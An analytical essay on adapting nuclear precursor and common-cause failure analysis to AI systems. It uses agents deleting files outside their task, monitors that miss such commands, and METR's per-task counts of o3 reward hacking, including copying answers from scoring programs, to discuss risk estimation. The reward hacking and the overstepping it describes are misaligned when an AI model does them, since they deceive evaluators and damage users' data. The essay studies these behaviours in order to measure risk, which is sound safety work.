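# Precursor analysis applied to AI systems: the assumptions of independence, stationarity and scale

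## How precursor analysis gets from a near miss to a risk estimate

Precursor analysis estimates the risk of a rare accident from events that could have led to it but did not. Engineers developed it for nuclear power plants at the end of the 1970s, and aviation, chemical manufacturing and health care have their own ways of studying near accidents. The nuclear version suits a small fleet of machines that change slowly. An AI developer, by contrast, runs very many identical copies of one model, replaces the model often, and may put so many conversations and tasks through it that a one-in-a-billion event happens every week. Whether the method works for AI depends on three assumptions in its calculations: that failures are independent, that their rate stays the same over the period studied (stationarity), and that the amount of operation is modest.

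A precursor is an event that forms part of a possible accident sequence but did not end in the accident. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) uses the term "near miss" only for precursors that lacked very little of what an accident requires. Hot gas had leaked past the space shuttle's O-ring seals on several launches before Challenger, and any of those launches would have ended the same way on a cold enough morning. Relief valves had stuck open at reactors before one stuck open at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the core partly melted. Corcoran notes that few engineers had thought of the earlier valve failures as the start of a possible meltdown, because few believed that operators would misread the symptoms.

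Analysts count near misses because accidents are rare. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, points out that nuclear plants and airlines investigate each accident in great detail but have few to learn from. An investigator looking at a single accident may also struggle to tell a real precursor from a coincidence. Near misses are more common. Corcoran estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that there are about ten events at each level of severity for every one at the next level up.

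### Origin of the nuclear programme

WASH-1400, a 1975 study, was the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial reactors in the United States. Such an assessment lists the ways an accident could unfold and assigns a probability to each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a review group, the Lewis Committee, to evaluate the study. In 1978 the committee recommended making more use of operating data and applying probabilistic risk assessment to potentially significant sequences and precursors as they appeared. The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March 1979, and the NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004).

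Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the first study for the NRC, and a subcontractor, SAI, did much of the work. The reviewers read about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. They wanted one number for the whole industry, so they used generic models that barely distinguished one plant from another, and models of individual plants came later.

### From event report to conditional probability

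Federal rules require nuclear plant operators to tell the NRC when a plant departs from its licensing basis or when a safety function fails or degrades. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe, so compliance is, in Sattison's words, "virtually absolute". Reporting to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of dangerous events mainly from pilots, is voluntary, and Tamuz warns that a change in the number of reports does not reliably indicate a change in safety.

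Staff at Idaho National Laboratory then screen each report against a list of criteria. They look for unplanned shutdowns with complications, events that can start core damage (such as a loss of off-site power), and failed safety systems. They also keep any other event that an experienced reviewer thinks could have ended badly. Screening removes about 85% of the reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). An analyst then assesses the rest, often needing only a rough calculation with pessimistic inputs. If the risk is trivial even with those inputs, the analyst drops the event.

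Analysts map each event that passes screening onto an event tree. The tree starts from an initiating event, which begins an accident sequence and requires the safeguards to act, and it forks at each safeguard into "works" and "fails". Every path ends in either a safe state or core damage, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. A fault tree traces a failed safeguard back to the broken parts and human errors that could explain the failure, and is used to calculate the probability at a fork.

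The programme's first trees covered four initiating events: loss of the main feedwater that draws heat from the reactor, loss of off-site power, a small leak of coolant, and a break in a steam line. The analysts estimated the rate of each event from the pooled operating record of 1969 to 1979. They calculated the probability of failure at each fork by dividing the number of failures in that record by an estimate of how often tests and real events had required the equipment to work. Some events fitted none of these trees and needed their own.

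The last step is to calculate the conditional accident probability, which is the probability that the accident would follow given what the analyst observed. Nuclear practice calls it the conditional core damage probability, or CCDP. Under the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, the analyst assigns a probability of 1 to the initiating event that occurred and 0 to every other initiating event. The analyst also marks failed equipment as failed, and the plant's computer model then calculates the CCDP. *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, an NRC conference paper, explains how the calculation allows for recovery. A failure that happened enters the tree at the probability that nobody recovers from it, and other failures that might have occurred with it enter at their ordinary random probability.

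Many reports concern equipment that was out of service while nothing else went wrong. Because there is no initiating event to condition on, the analyst calculates how much the outage raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If an outage and an initiating event coincide, the programme records the higher of the two results.

An event counts as a precursor if its probability of leading to core damage is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and as a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress, if that probability is at least 10⁻³. For initiating events, the precursor threshold rises to the plant's conditional core damage probability (CCDP) for an unrecovered loss of feedwater or an unrecovered loss of the condenser that takes up waste heat, whichever is larger, if that exceeds 10⁻⁶. This rule has kept routine shutdowns off the list of precursors since 1988.

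The loss of power at Catawba 2 in February 1996 is an example of a significant precursor. A transformer shorted out during a storm and the plant lost its outside power. Both emergency diesel generators started, but the breaker that should have connected one of them failed to close, and the operators took almost two and a half hours to close it. The core was not damaged, but the NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 2 × 10⁻³. The 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry, at 0.4, is listed first among the top US precursors in a set of NRC slides.

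### Why successes get no credit

In every near miss, something worked and the accident did not happen. If the analyst treated that success as certain, the conditional accident probability would always be zero. The NRC handbook avoids this with a rule called the "Failure Memory Approach", which keeps the failures that occurred as failures but gives any component that worked, or that the event did not require, its ordinary chance of failing.

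The rule is deliberately asymmetric. The analyst takes the failures that occurred as given but allows for the chance that each success could have been a failure, so the result estimates how likely the event was to become an accident. The same reasoning applies to people's actions. If an operator shut down a leaking pump just before it seized, the analyst includes the chance that the operator would have come too late.

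### A worked example

Take a plant with a single type of initiating event, which happens once in ten years, or 0.1 per reactor-year. Two safeguards stand behind it, each of which fails once in 100 demands, and the accident needs both to fail. If they fail independently, the accident rate is

0.1 × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

Now let the initiating event occur and one safeguard fail. The 0.1 drops out, because the event has happened, and so does one of the two factors of 10⁻². What remains is 10⁻², the chance that the other safeguard would have failed too. The same plant can produce milder precursors:

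| What happened | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event, one safeguard failed | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Initiating event, both safeguards worked | 10⁻² × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| No initiating event, one safeguard out of action for a month | (0.1 ÷ 12) × (10⁻² − 10⁻⁴) | about 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Near misses are worth analysing because they happen much more often than accidents. A fleet of 100 such plants would have an accident once in a thousand years on average. The probability of thirty years without one is 97% if the true rate is 10⁻⁵ per plant per year and 74% if it is ten times higher, so an accident-free record is weak evidence about which rate is correct. The same fleet would have ten initiating events a year, and a single safeguard would fail in one of them about every five years.

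A real plant has many types of initiating event, and the estimate for the whole plant is a sum over them:

accident rate = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … = Σ λᵢpᵢ

Here λᵢ is the rate at which events of type i occur, and pᵢ is the conditional probability of an accident once such an event has begun. The analyst calculates the rate as λᵢ = nᵢ / T, where nᵢ is the number of events counted and T is the exposure, the amount of operation the count covers. Multiplying the accident rate by some future exposure gives the expected number of accidents.

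pᵢ must be the probability at the moment the event begins, before anyone knows which safeguards worked. Adding up the scores of past events instead overestimates the risk, because those scores account for safeguards that failed but ignore the ones that worked. In the worked example, the average score per initiating event would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴, four times the true value of 10⁻⁴.

### Where the assumptions enter

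The calculation assumes independence in two places. One is the multiplication of 10⁻² by 10⁻², which assumes that the failure of one safeguard doesn't change the other's chance of failing. If a shared cause made the second safeguard fail half the time when the first had failed, the conditional accident probability would be 5 × 10⁻³ and the accident rate 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. That is fifty times the independent figure, even though each safeguard on its own would still fail once in 100 demands. Nuclear analysts know this and model shared causes explicitly.

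The events counted in n must also be independent. Ten independent events in 100 reactor-years give a rate of 0.1 per reactor-year, with a standard error of about 0.03. If one bad batch of valves caused all ten, the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information, would be near one.

The estimate λ = n / T assumes stationarity. Applied to 1969 to 1979, it treats a reactor-year at the start of that period as interchangeable with one at the end. The NRC handbook gives related guidance, telling analysts not to revise the rate of an initiating event based on the event under study. Such a revision answers a different question from how serious the event was. It also assumes that the plant still behaves as it did in the past, whereas a failure that caused the initiating event has presumably raised the rate.

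Analysts therefore have to decide how widely to pool data. Sattison writes that a reactor model too specific to one plant leaves too little data to evaluate events with confidence, while one that is too generic yields few insights. The programme sorted plants into classes by how they respond to an initiating event, and redrew those classes several times in the 1980s.

The expected number of accidents depends on exposure as well as on the accident rate. For a fleet of 100 reactors, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year means 0.001 expected accidents a year, and a regulator can set smaller risks aside. The threshold of 10⁻⁶ suits a fleet of this size. In recent years, the initial screening has covered 100 to 200 full reports annually. If 200 events all fell just below the threshold, together they would add about 0.0002 expected accidents a year. With a million such events a week, the threshold would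 exclude about one expected accident a week.

### The same terms for AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply the nuclear industry's risk assessment methods to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines event trees and fault trees much as reactor engineers do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) cites the core-damage calculation as a precedent. It also names two of the obstacles, which are that AI systems adapt to new contexts and that their inner workings are hard to inspect.

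| Nuclear plant | AI system |
|---|---|
| Plant design | Model version: one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces |
| Reactor | Copy: one running instance of a model version |
| Reactor-year | Episode: one conversation or agent task from start to finish |
| Loss of off-site power | Initiating event, such as an agent's command to delete files outside its task |
| Diesel generator | Safeguard, such as a monitor, a permission limit or a human reviewer |
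| Core damage | Accident, such as the permanent loss of those files |
| Event report | Incident report or flagged transcript |

The row for the copy fits worst, because two copies of a model version have exactly the same weights, while two reactors of the same design differ in their welds, maintenance and crews. A version's surroundings can also change while its weights stay the same, and an analyst has to log those changes separately. For example, a tighter permission limit lowers p, and a new prompt or tool can shift λ.

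*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an unplanned and unacceptable event that caused no loss but could have done so under other conditions. The paper avoids the word "accident" so that its analysis also covers deliberate misuse. This choice of word doesn't affect the sum, as long as the analyst decides in advance which outcome counts as the harm.

Getting researchers to agree on the tree is harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that researchers dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of the key parameters. Disagreement about the values makes p uncertain, but disagreement about the structure can leave a near miss with no tree to place it on. The near miss then gets no score, much like the stuck valves before Three Mile Island.

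When the event tree is clear, the same calculation applies to AI agents. Suppose an agent issues a destructive command in one episode out of 100,000, and a permission limit and a monitor each miss one such command in 100. The accident rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per episode. A developer running a billion episodes a week should expect 10,000 initiating events, about 200 cases in which exactly one safeguard fails, and one accident each week. The tree has the same shape as the reactor's, but the reactor fleet would have a near miss of this kind only about once every five years. The developer's 200 weekly near misses also all come from the same model weights.

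### Six inferences from a near miss

People draw different kinds of conclusions from a near miss, and these rely on different parts of precursor analysis. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes between studying the causes of one incident, looking for patterns across many, and forecasting how often incidents will recur. It describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. Dividing these categories further gives six inferences to test against AI systems.

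1. **The failure is possible.** One well-documented event is enough. The claim involves no rate and no exposure.
2. **What caused it.** An investigator reconstructs the event and looks for the conditions that produced it. The evidence lies mostly in the event itself.
3. **Which failures matter most.** The analyst ranks precursors by conditional accident probability. The ranking tolerates an error that inflates every score alike, but a shared cause that links only some of the safeguards can reorder it.
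4. **Whether risk is rising.** This takes a comparison between periods, and so it needs reporting and screening that stayed the same, and exposure figures for both periods.
5. **How often the accident will occur.** Only the full sum answers this, and the simple version of the sum needs all three assumptions at once.
6. **Few precursors mean safety.** Here the evidence is an absence. Corcoran asks whether Concorde, which a piece of debris on the runway eventually brought down, had taken off over debris on other occasions that nobody recorded. A monitor that misses most of an agent's destructive commands would likewise leave its developer with a short list of precursors.

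## How nuclear analysts handle failures with a shared cause

Precursor analysis of nuclear plants accounts for failures with a shared cause, although people often describe the method as assuming that component failures are independent. When two identical diesel generators must respond to the same initiating event, an analyst does not simply multiply their failure probabilities, 10⁻² by 10⁻², because whatever stops one might also stop the other. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (NUREG-2225, 2018) traces this practice to WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study. WASH-1400 called these failures "common-mode" and included a broad range of causes, from a shared manufacturing process to an outside event that hits several machines at once.

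Failures with a shared cause matter because safety systems rely heavily on backup equipment. The NRC says that the accident at Three Mile Island and the 1985 loss of both main and auxiliary feedwater at the Davis-Besse plant involved such failures.

A 1983 NRC guide sorted dependent failures by how an analyst can model them. Analysts model fires, earthquakes and other hazards that damage many things at once separately. If two systems need the same power supply, the analyst draws that dependence into the fault tree. The remaining failures come from shared influences that can't be drawn as physical connections, such as a common design, manufacturer, maintenance crew or test procedure. The guide used the term "common-cause failure" only for this last group, and most later risk assessments have done the same.

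### Causes, coupling factors and component groups

In a common-cause failure, several redundant components fail from one shared cause within the period the plant needs them, often 24 hours. The failures don't have to happen at the same moment. Poor maintenance can cause two pumps to fail a few hours apart, for example. The models in common use allow for this, unlike "shock" models, in which a single event may disable several components at once.

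A failure with a shared cause requires both the cause and a coupling factor that lets it reach more than one component. For example, the cause might be a badly written maintenance procedure, and the coupling factor is that crews follow the same procedure on both pumps. Other coupling factors include shared hardware, operating staff and surroundings.

Analysts then group the components. A component group (in full, a common-cause component group) is a set of usually similar components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, such as the emergency diesels of one reactor. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* (2025) gives the working rule that redundant components go into one group if the analyst uses the same failure data for them. Emergency diesels from different manufacturers therefore usually share a group. The boundary is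 partly a matter of convenience, because a backup diesel different enough to need its own data stays out even though the NRC expects shared maintenance and surroundings to link it to the others.

### The alpha-factor model

The NRC calculates its common-cause probabilities with the alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu published in 1987. For a group of two components, the analyst sorts the failure events in the operating record by how many components each one disabled. The fraction that disabled only one is α₁, and the fraction that disabled both is α₂. If 95 events disabled a single pump and 5 disabled both, α₂ is 0.05.

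The probability that both components fail is then

P(both fail) = (α₁Q)² + α₂Q.

The first term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. The second covers one cause that disables both. (The formula assumes that crews stagger their tests of the two components, and other schedules need a slightly different one.) Once the analyst has seen one component fail, the probability for the other becomes

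P(other fails, given one failure) = α₁Q + α₂.

With Q = 0.01 and α₂ = 0.05, the first formula gives 0.0095² + 0.0005, or 5.9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁴ under independence. About 85% of that 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ comes from the shared cause. The second formula gives about 0.06, so after one observed failure, the other component is about six times as likely to fail. Dividing the first formula by Q would give 0.0590 instead of the 0.0595 from the NRC's version, a difference too small to matter given the uncertainty in α₂.

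| α₂ | Both fail | Other fails, given one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1 |

The 0.05 is on the high side for real equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an average α₂ of 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. Even that value roughly doubles the probability of losing both pumps if Q is 0.01.

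If the two safeguards in the earlier worked example were a pair of this kind, with α₂ at 0.05, the accident rate would rise from 10⁻⁵ to 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The same near miss, in which one safeguard failed, would score 0.06 instead of 0.01.

Shared causes account for even more of the risk in larger groups. For a group of four emergency diesels, the NRC estimates that a fraction 0.00154 of failure events disable all four, and that the probability of losing all four to a shared cause is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Those figures imply that a single diesel fails with probability of about 0.03. If the diesels failed independently, the probability of losing all four would be 0.03⁴, or roughly 8 × 10⁻⁷. Shared causes therefore raise the probability of losing all four nearly sixtyfold, even though fewer than two failure events in a thousand disable the whole group.

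In the bottom row of the table, α₂ is 1, so both components fail together as often as either one fails, and the second adds no protection. Two copies of the same model version that receive the same input come close to this limit, because they share the same weights and any flaws in them. How close they come depends on how much randomness is involved in generating the model's output.

### The painted diesel generator

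An analyst cannot work out from a formula which failures have a cause that could be shared. The NRC gave guidance on this in the 2018 report, which it wrote for the Significance Determination Process, its procedure for grading how serious a plant's lapse was. The NRC warns in the report that other programmes, including the precursor programme, should judge case by case whether the same treatment suits them. Its handbook for analysts of operational events has included similar guidance since 2013.

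In one of the report's cases, an emergency diesel failed to start in a monthly test because paint had stuck two rods in the fuel linkage. Workers had painted the machine right after the previous successful test, so it may have been unable to start for most of a month. Nobody had recently painted the other diesel in the group.

The NRC looked at why nobody had noticed the failure, rather than treating it as a single unlucky event. The plant's procedures required staff to check that equipment still worked after maintenance, and they had not done this properly. The requirement covered every diesel in the group. Only an unrelated routine test revealed the problem, and on another maintenance schedule the painters might have finished both machines before anyone tried to start either.

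The NRC defines the cause of a failure as the faulty process, so inspectors are to write "inadequate test control" without naming the part that broke. If a page is missing from an emergency procedure, the plant should put the page back, review how it controls its procedures, and check a sample of them for other errors.

A broad definition of shared cause also covers failures that look different. For example, if poor procedure control leaves one motor-operated valve with a wrongly set limit switch, it could also leave the valve's twin with badly installed packing. Checking the twin's limit switch would not detect the bad packing, even though both valves would have failed from the same cause.

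A successful test of a failed component's twin does not rule out a shared cause. Plants must test the twin to show that they may keep operating, but the NRC gives a pass no credit in the risk calculation, following the rule that analysts keep observed failures in the calculation and treat successes as chance. With the illustrative values, the second component would work about 94 times in 100 even after the first had failed, so a pass is likely whether or not the faulty process could spread. The analyst wants to know how likely the plant was to lose both components, and a pass shows only that the twin worked that day.

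### The operators' objection

Plant operators have put considerable effort into showing that particular failures were isolated, by testing the surviving equipment or comparing its parts with the broken ones. Whether the analyst increases the shared-cause term after a failure can decide how serious the lapse appears. In the two-component example, the term is α₂Q, or 0.0005, before any failure. After one failure it is α₂, or 0.05, a hundred times larger.

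In *Common Cause Failure Methods Impacting SDP Evaluations*, Krueger and Slider (2017) presented the industry's case to the NRC on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. They argued that the NRC's database could lead to overestimates, and that an assessment should reflect the defences of the plant in question. They also warned that the approach could discourage behaviour that improves safety. They charted the calculated risk of an event as the common-cause probability rises by factors of up to 233, to show how much of the result came from that input.

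They proposed instead to show a range of results and let analysts weigh evidence that the formula leaves out, such as extra training before a job, supervision, quality inspections, and the time a second failure would have needed to develop. The NRC's *Summary of the September 19, 2017, Public Meeting* (2017) records an offer to try the industry's ideas in table-top exercises. Talks continued that December (Schwab, *Summary of the December 14, 2017, Public Phone Call*, 2018), but the September 2018 report kept the existing approach.

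The NRC replies that the operators look too narrowly at the part that broke. In one case, a diesel leaked oil because a plastic shipping plug had never been replaced with a metal cap. The other four diesels had metal caps, but the NRC blamed poor control of purchasing, which could have put a wrong part into any of them. In another case, the rubber in a joint between engine and generator had cracked with age. The other diesels had similar cracks, though the plant could argue that they would not have failed at the same time. The NRC answers that the same failure to follow up known defects could have let a faster-developing fault through. Its failure data already account for timing. They also reflect routine defences such as staggered work and separate maintenance crews, because the plants in the record had those too.

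The way α₂ is calculated supports the NRC's position in the dispute over isolated failures. α₂ is the fraction of all failure events that turned out to be shared, and the total includes isolated failures like that of the painted diesel, whose twin was unaffected. An analyst who excused every such event afterwards would be basing the probability of a shared failure on the outcome. The operators have a stronger case about the size of α₂, because an industry-wide value doesn't reflect how likely a particular plant's lapse was to spread.

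### Averages, and causes that cross systems

The NRC concedes that its alphas average over failures with many different causes, so the result for a particular lapse may be too high or too low. It uses them anyway because leaving the common-cause probability where it was before the failure would always understate the risk. Another problem is that inspectors define the cause broadly, as a faulty process, while the people who code the database usually record a more immediate cause, because failure reports often don't identify the root cause.

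A second gap is that standard models cover shared causes only within a single component group. They leave out causes that affect several systems, such as a poor maintenance process that damages pumps in one system and valves in another. The NRC explains that its data are grouped the same way, and that groups spanning several systems would become too large to handle. It acknowledges that leaving these causes out can understate the risk.

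Equipment of different designs can still fail from a shared cause. In 1998, packing failures affected both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps at one plant. The plant used two kinds of pump to avoid depending on a single source of power, but the pumps had similar parts. The NRC still advises analysts not to model such cases explicitly, because the data are so sparse that the added uncertainty would outweigh the benefit. It advises them to treat the possible underestimate from leaving these cases out as an uncertainty.

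### Splitting the average by cause

A natural remedy for the industry's complaint is to match α₂ to the cause of the failure. If damp air caused a failure, for example, analysts would use an α₂ calculated only from failures that the environment caused. O'Connor and Mosleh proposed a version of the model that does this in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. Hunter, Ng and colleagues (2023) describe how the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory examined that version for use in grading events in *Research Activities Associated with the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failures*.

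Ma and colleagues sort the recorded failures into five groups by cause: component, design, environment, human and other. For each group, they divide the number of shared failures by the total number of failures. For pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.015 for design errors, 0.019 for human errors and 0.035 for environmental causes, compared with 0.0107 for all causes together. Using the number for a specific cause would therefore not always help the operators. If a pump failed to start after a maintenance error, for example, using the number for human errors would nearly double the estimate.

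Common-cause failures at US nuclear plants have become rarer, which is good for safety but leaves analysts little data for their estimates. Ma and colleagues count 164 such events from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020, a fall from about 33 a year to about 3. Wishart (2026), in *Modeling Common Cause Failures*, a review for the Electric Power Research Institute, points out that once analysts split so few events by cause, the result mostly reflects the estimate they started with. The database also allows only one cause per event, although several conditions may have combined to produce it.

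Ma and colleagues share some of these doubts. For now they prefer numbers split by type of component, such as pumps, valves and generators, because the cause categories often match poorly with the lapses inspectors identify.

### Causes shared between reactors

Some sites have two or more reactors that can use each other's diesel generators. Several NRC models had assumed that a shared cause affects equipment across reactors as readily as within one, and this assumption dominated the calculated risk of some events. The NRC tested it by searching 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, and found ten cases of similar failures at neighbouring reactors close together in time.

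The NRC now tells analysts to multiply the shared-failure alphas by 0.1 when a group spans reactors. For the four diesels, this cuts the probability of losing all of them from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. A reduction is plausible, but the factor of 0.1 is a provisional judgement. The search could have missed cases where single failures at different reactors had the same cause, and ten events are too few to estimate separate values for many kinds of equipment. In July 2026, Ma and colleagues still described a fuller study as planned.

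Six of the ten events involved strainers, which keep debris out of the cooling water. Neighbouring reactors can draw on the same water, and the NRC notes that ice or marine life may link strainer failures across those reactors as strongly as within a single reactor. A shared environment can therefore make failures at two separate plants much less independent.

### What carries over to AI systems

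This reasoning also works well for AI agents. Suppose one copy of an agent deletes files outside its task. The developer can ask which process let this happen, as the NRC did about the paint. Perhaps the training rewarded finishing quickly, or nobody tested the agent with that tool. The developer then lists what else went through the same process. That includes every copy of the model version, and the coupling factors include the weights, the instructions and the tools. The same flaw might lead another copy to expose a password instead of deleting a file. A second copy could do the task well and still have the flaw, just as the second diesel could start successfully and still have the same fault as the first.

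Redundant software is the closest nuclear parallel to AI systems. Ma and colleagues define a common-cause failure of software as the simultaneous failure of redundant programs that perform the same function. The NRC has asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience can supply the parameters for such failures. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* discusses the agency's separate guidance on defence in depth and diversity, which addresses hidden design defects in digital control systems. Diversity means using different designs to do the same job, so that one defect does not disable everything.

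The nuclear alphas do not apply to AI systems. They come from decades of failure reports that specialists coded event by event, and even that record has too little data to split reliably by cause. AI incident analysis is too young to have a record of that length. The model also needs a separate alpha for every possible number of simultaneous failures, so four diesel generators require four alphas and ten thousand copies of an AI system require ten thousand.

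Using the pumps' α₂ of 0.01 for copies of an AI model would be worse than having no number. The pumps' α₂ is low partly because the pumps differ in wear and maintenance, whereas the copies have identical weights. For copies that receive the same input, an analyst would do better to start with α₂ near 1 and lower it only on evidence that their failures diverge.

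## What one failure of a copy says about all the other copies

An analyst who sees one copy of an AI model fail should expect more failures from the rest. The copies are "not independent" in this sense, even though one copy's output usually doesn't affect another's.

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next fragment of text and drawing one at random. Two copies of the same model version that receive the same input start from the same probabilities, but each makes its own draws. Their outputs are therefore independent given the weights and the input, as long as the copies don't exchange messages or work on the same files.

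In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used records of a small Llama model that attempted 500 maths problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions, to check whether something about a session affected all its attempts. If it had, the success rate on a given problem would have differed between sessions. The rates hardly differed, and the correlation within a session was about 0.0007. The records cover maths, not misconduct, but the model samples its text the same way for both.

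Every copy of a model has the same unknown chance of failing on a given input. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability, which is the probability that an output sampled from the model in response to one fixed query shows a specified behaviour. A developer who sees one copy fail therefore learns something about how likely the other copies are to fail on the same input.

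### A failed pump and a failed copy

A pump may fail because that particular unit is defective. In the NRC's case of the painted diesel generator, the same careless process could have affected the twin generator, but the paint was on only one machine and the crew could remove it.

All copies of a model have the same weights, so any defect in a failed copy is also in the others. Shutting down the failed copy doesn't remove the defect, because the next copy will have it too. An analyst should therefore learn more about the whole population from one failed copy than from one failed pump, which may have a defect that other pumps lack.

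Suppose for now that every episode has the same unknown failure probability θ. The episodes are then exchangeable, meaning that the number of failures matters but their order doesn't. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti lets the analyst treat such a sequence as if θ were drawn once from a distribution and every episode then failed independently with probability θ. That distribution represents the analyst's uncertainty about θ.

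The chance that the first episode fails is E[θ], the average of θ over that distribution, and the chance that two episodes both fail is E[θ²]. So

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ²] / E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

If the analyst knows θ exactly, the variance is zero and a failure does not change the estimate. The more uncertain the analyst is about θ, the more one failure raises the estimate.

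The Beta distribution makes the arithmetic easy because a Beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b), each failure adds 1 to a, and each clean episode adds 1 to b. If the starting belief, or prior, is Beta(0.01, 99.99), its mean is 0.01/100, or 10⁻⁴. The rate then has about a 92% chance of being below one in a million, far below the mean, and about a 2% chance of being above one in a thousand. A developer might hold this prior if they think that a version almost certainly never deletes files outside its task, but admit that the training may have gone wrong.

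If the first episode fails, the distribution becomes Beta(1.01, 99.99), with a mean of 1.01/101, or 10⁻². That one failure raises the expected failure rate of every copy a hundredfold. Returning the estimate to 10⁻⁴ would take 9,999 further episodes without a failure.

The size of the jump depends on the prior, as three priors with the same mean show:

| Prior | Expected rate before | Expected rate after one failure in one trial |
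|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.01, 99.99) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Beta(100, 999,900) | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |

The prior in the bottom row carries as much information as a record of a million episodes with 100 failures, so one more failure barely changes the expected rate. In general, a failure multiplies the expected rate by about 1 + 1/a, however many clean episodes came before it, but those clean episodes lower the rate being multiplied. With the prior in the top row, a failure after a million clean episodes raises the expected rate about a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. Without those clean episodes, a failure also raises the rate about a hundredfold, but to 10⁻².

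Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets much smaller updates by comparing two possible rates. If a model gives one harmful answer to 520 test prompts, the odds that its true rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 rise by a factor of 1.54. If it gives none, the same odds fall by a factor of 0.77. When the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, one harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate, because the higher one would produce about five on average.

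Kaur's result and the Beta example are consistent. When two candidate rates differ by a factor of two, one failure can at most double the odds between them. The hundredfold jump occurs only if the analyst thought the behaviour was close to impossible but could not rule out that it was fairly common. Developers are often in that position when nobody has yet seen the behaviour in a new version.

### When the failure belongs to one unusual input

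Elicitation probabilities differ from input to input, so a developer can validly object that the failure came from one strange request and that most users will never send anything like it. A version's failure rate is the average of its elicitation probabilities over all the inputs it receives, and very different distributions of these probabilities can have the same average.

Two versions could each fail in one episode out of 10,000 but differ in how those failures are spread across inputs. Version A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any input, while version B always fails on one input in 10,000 and never on the rest. After a single failure, version A will almost certainly succeed if the same input is run again, but version B will fail on it every time. A failure of version B should therefore raise the estimated chance of failure for that input and similar ones, but not for unrelated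 requests.

Statisticians measure where a model lies between these extremes with the intraclass correlation, ρ. Bay and Yearick define it as the variance of the elicitation probabilities across inputs, divided by s(1 − s), where s is their average. It is 0 for version A and 1 for version B. Combined with the formula for a second failure, the definition gives

P(the same input fails again) = s + ρ(1 − s).

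When a behaviour is rare, s is negligible, and ρ is almost exactly the chance that a failure will repeat if the developer runs the same input again. If ρ is 0.3, about three in ten reruns of inputs that failed once will fail again.

This makes the objection easy to test, an advantage AI developers have over reactor operators. Nobody could repeat the storm that cut off Catawba 2 in 1996 and watch the breaker a hundred more times. A developer can restore the files and tools an agent had, run the same input a hundred times, and then run a hundred rewordings of it. If the original fails often and the rewordings never do, only a narrow set of inputs triggers the failure. If the rewordings also fail, the set is wider, and the developer has to estimate how much of the traffic falls inside it.

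The update for all traffic also depends on how the failing input was found. The Beta calculation assumes that it came from ordinary use, but testers often change the prompt until something fails. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can find behaviour too rare to come up in practice. Kaur adds that a hundred probes by an expert count as one trial if each is based on the answer to the last.

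### How much elicitation probabilities vary

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the clearest counts of misbehaviour by task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on software and research tasks and looked for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by copying the answer from the scoring program. In one set of tasks, HCAST, METR found cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%.

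That average describes hardly any of the tasks. METR's breakdown puts six of the eight cases in 18 runs of one task family and the other two in 6 runs of another. In the remaining 1,063 runs METR found none. A second set, RE-Bench, varied just as widely:

| Task | Runs with cheating | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry (RE-Bench) | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest (RE-Bench) | 12 | 28 | 43% |
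| Optimize a Kernel (RE-Bench) | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| All other RE-Bench runs | 0 | 55 | 0% |
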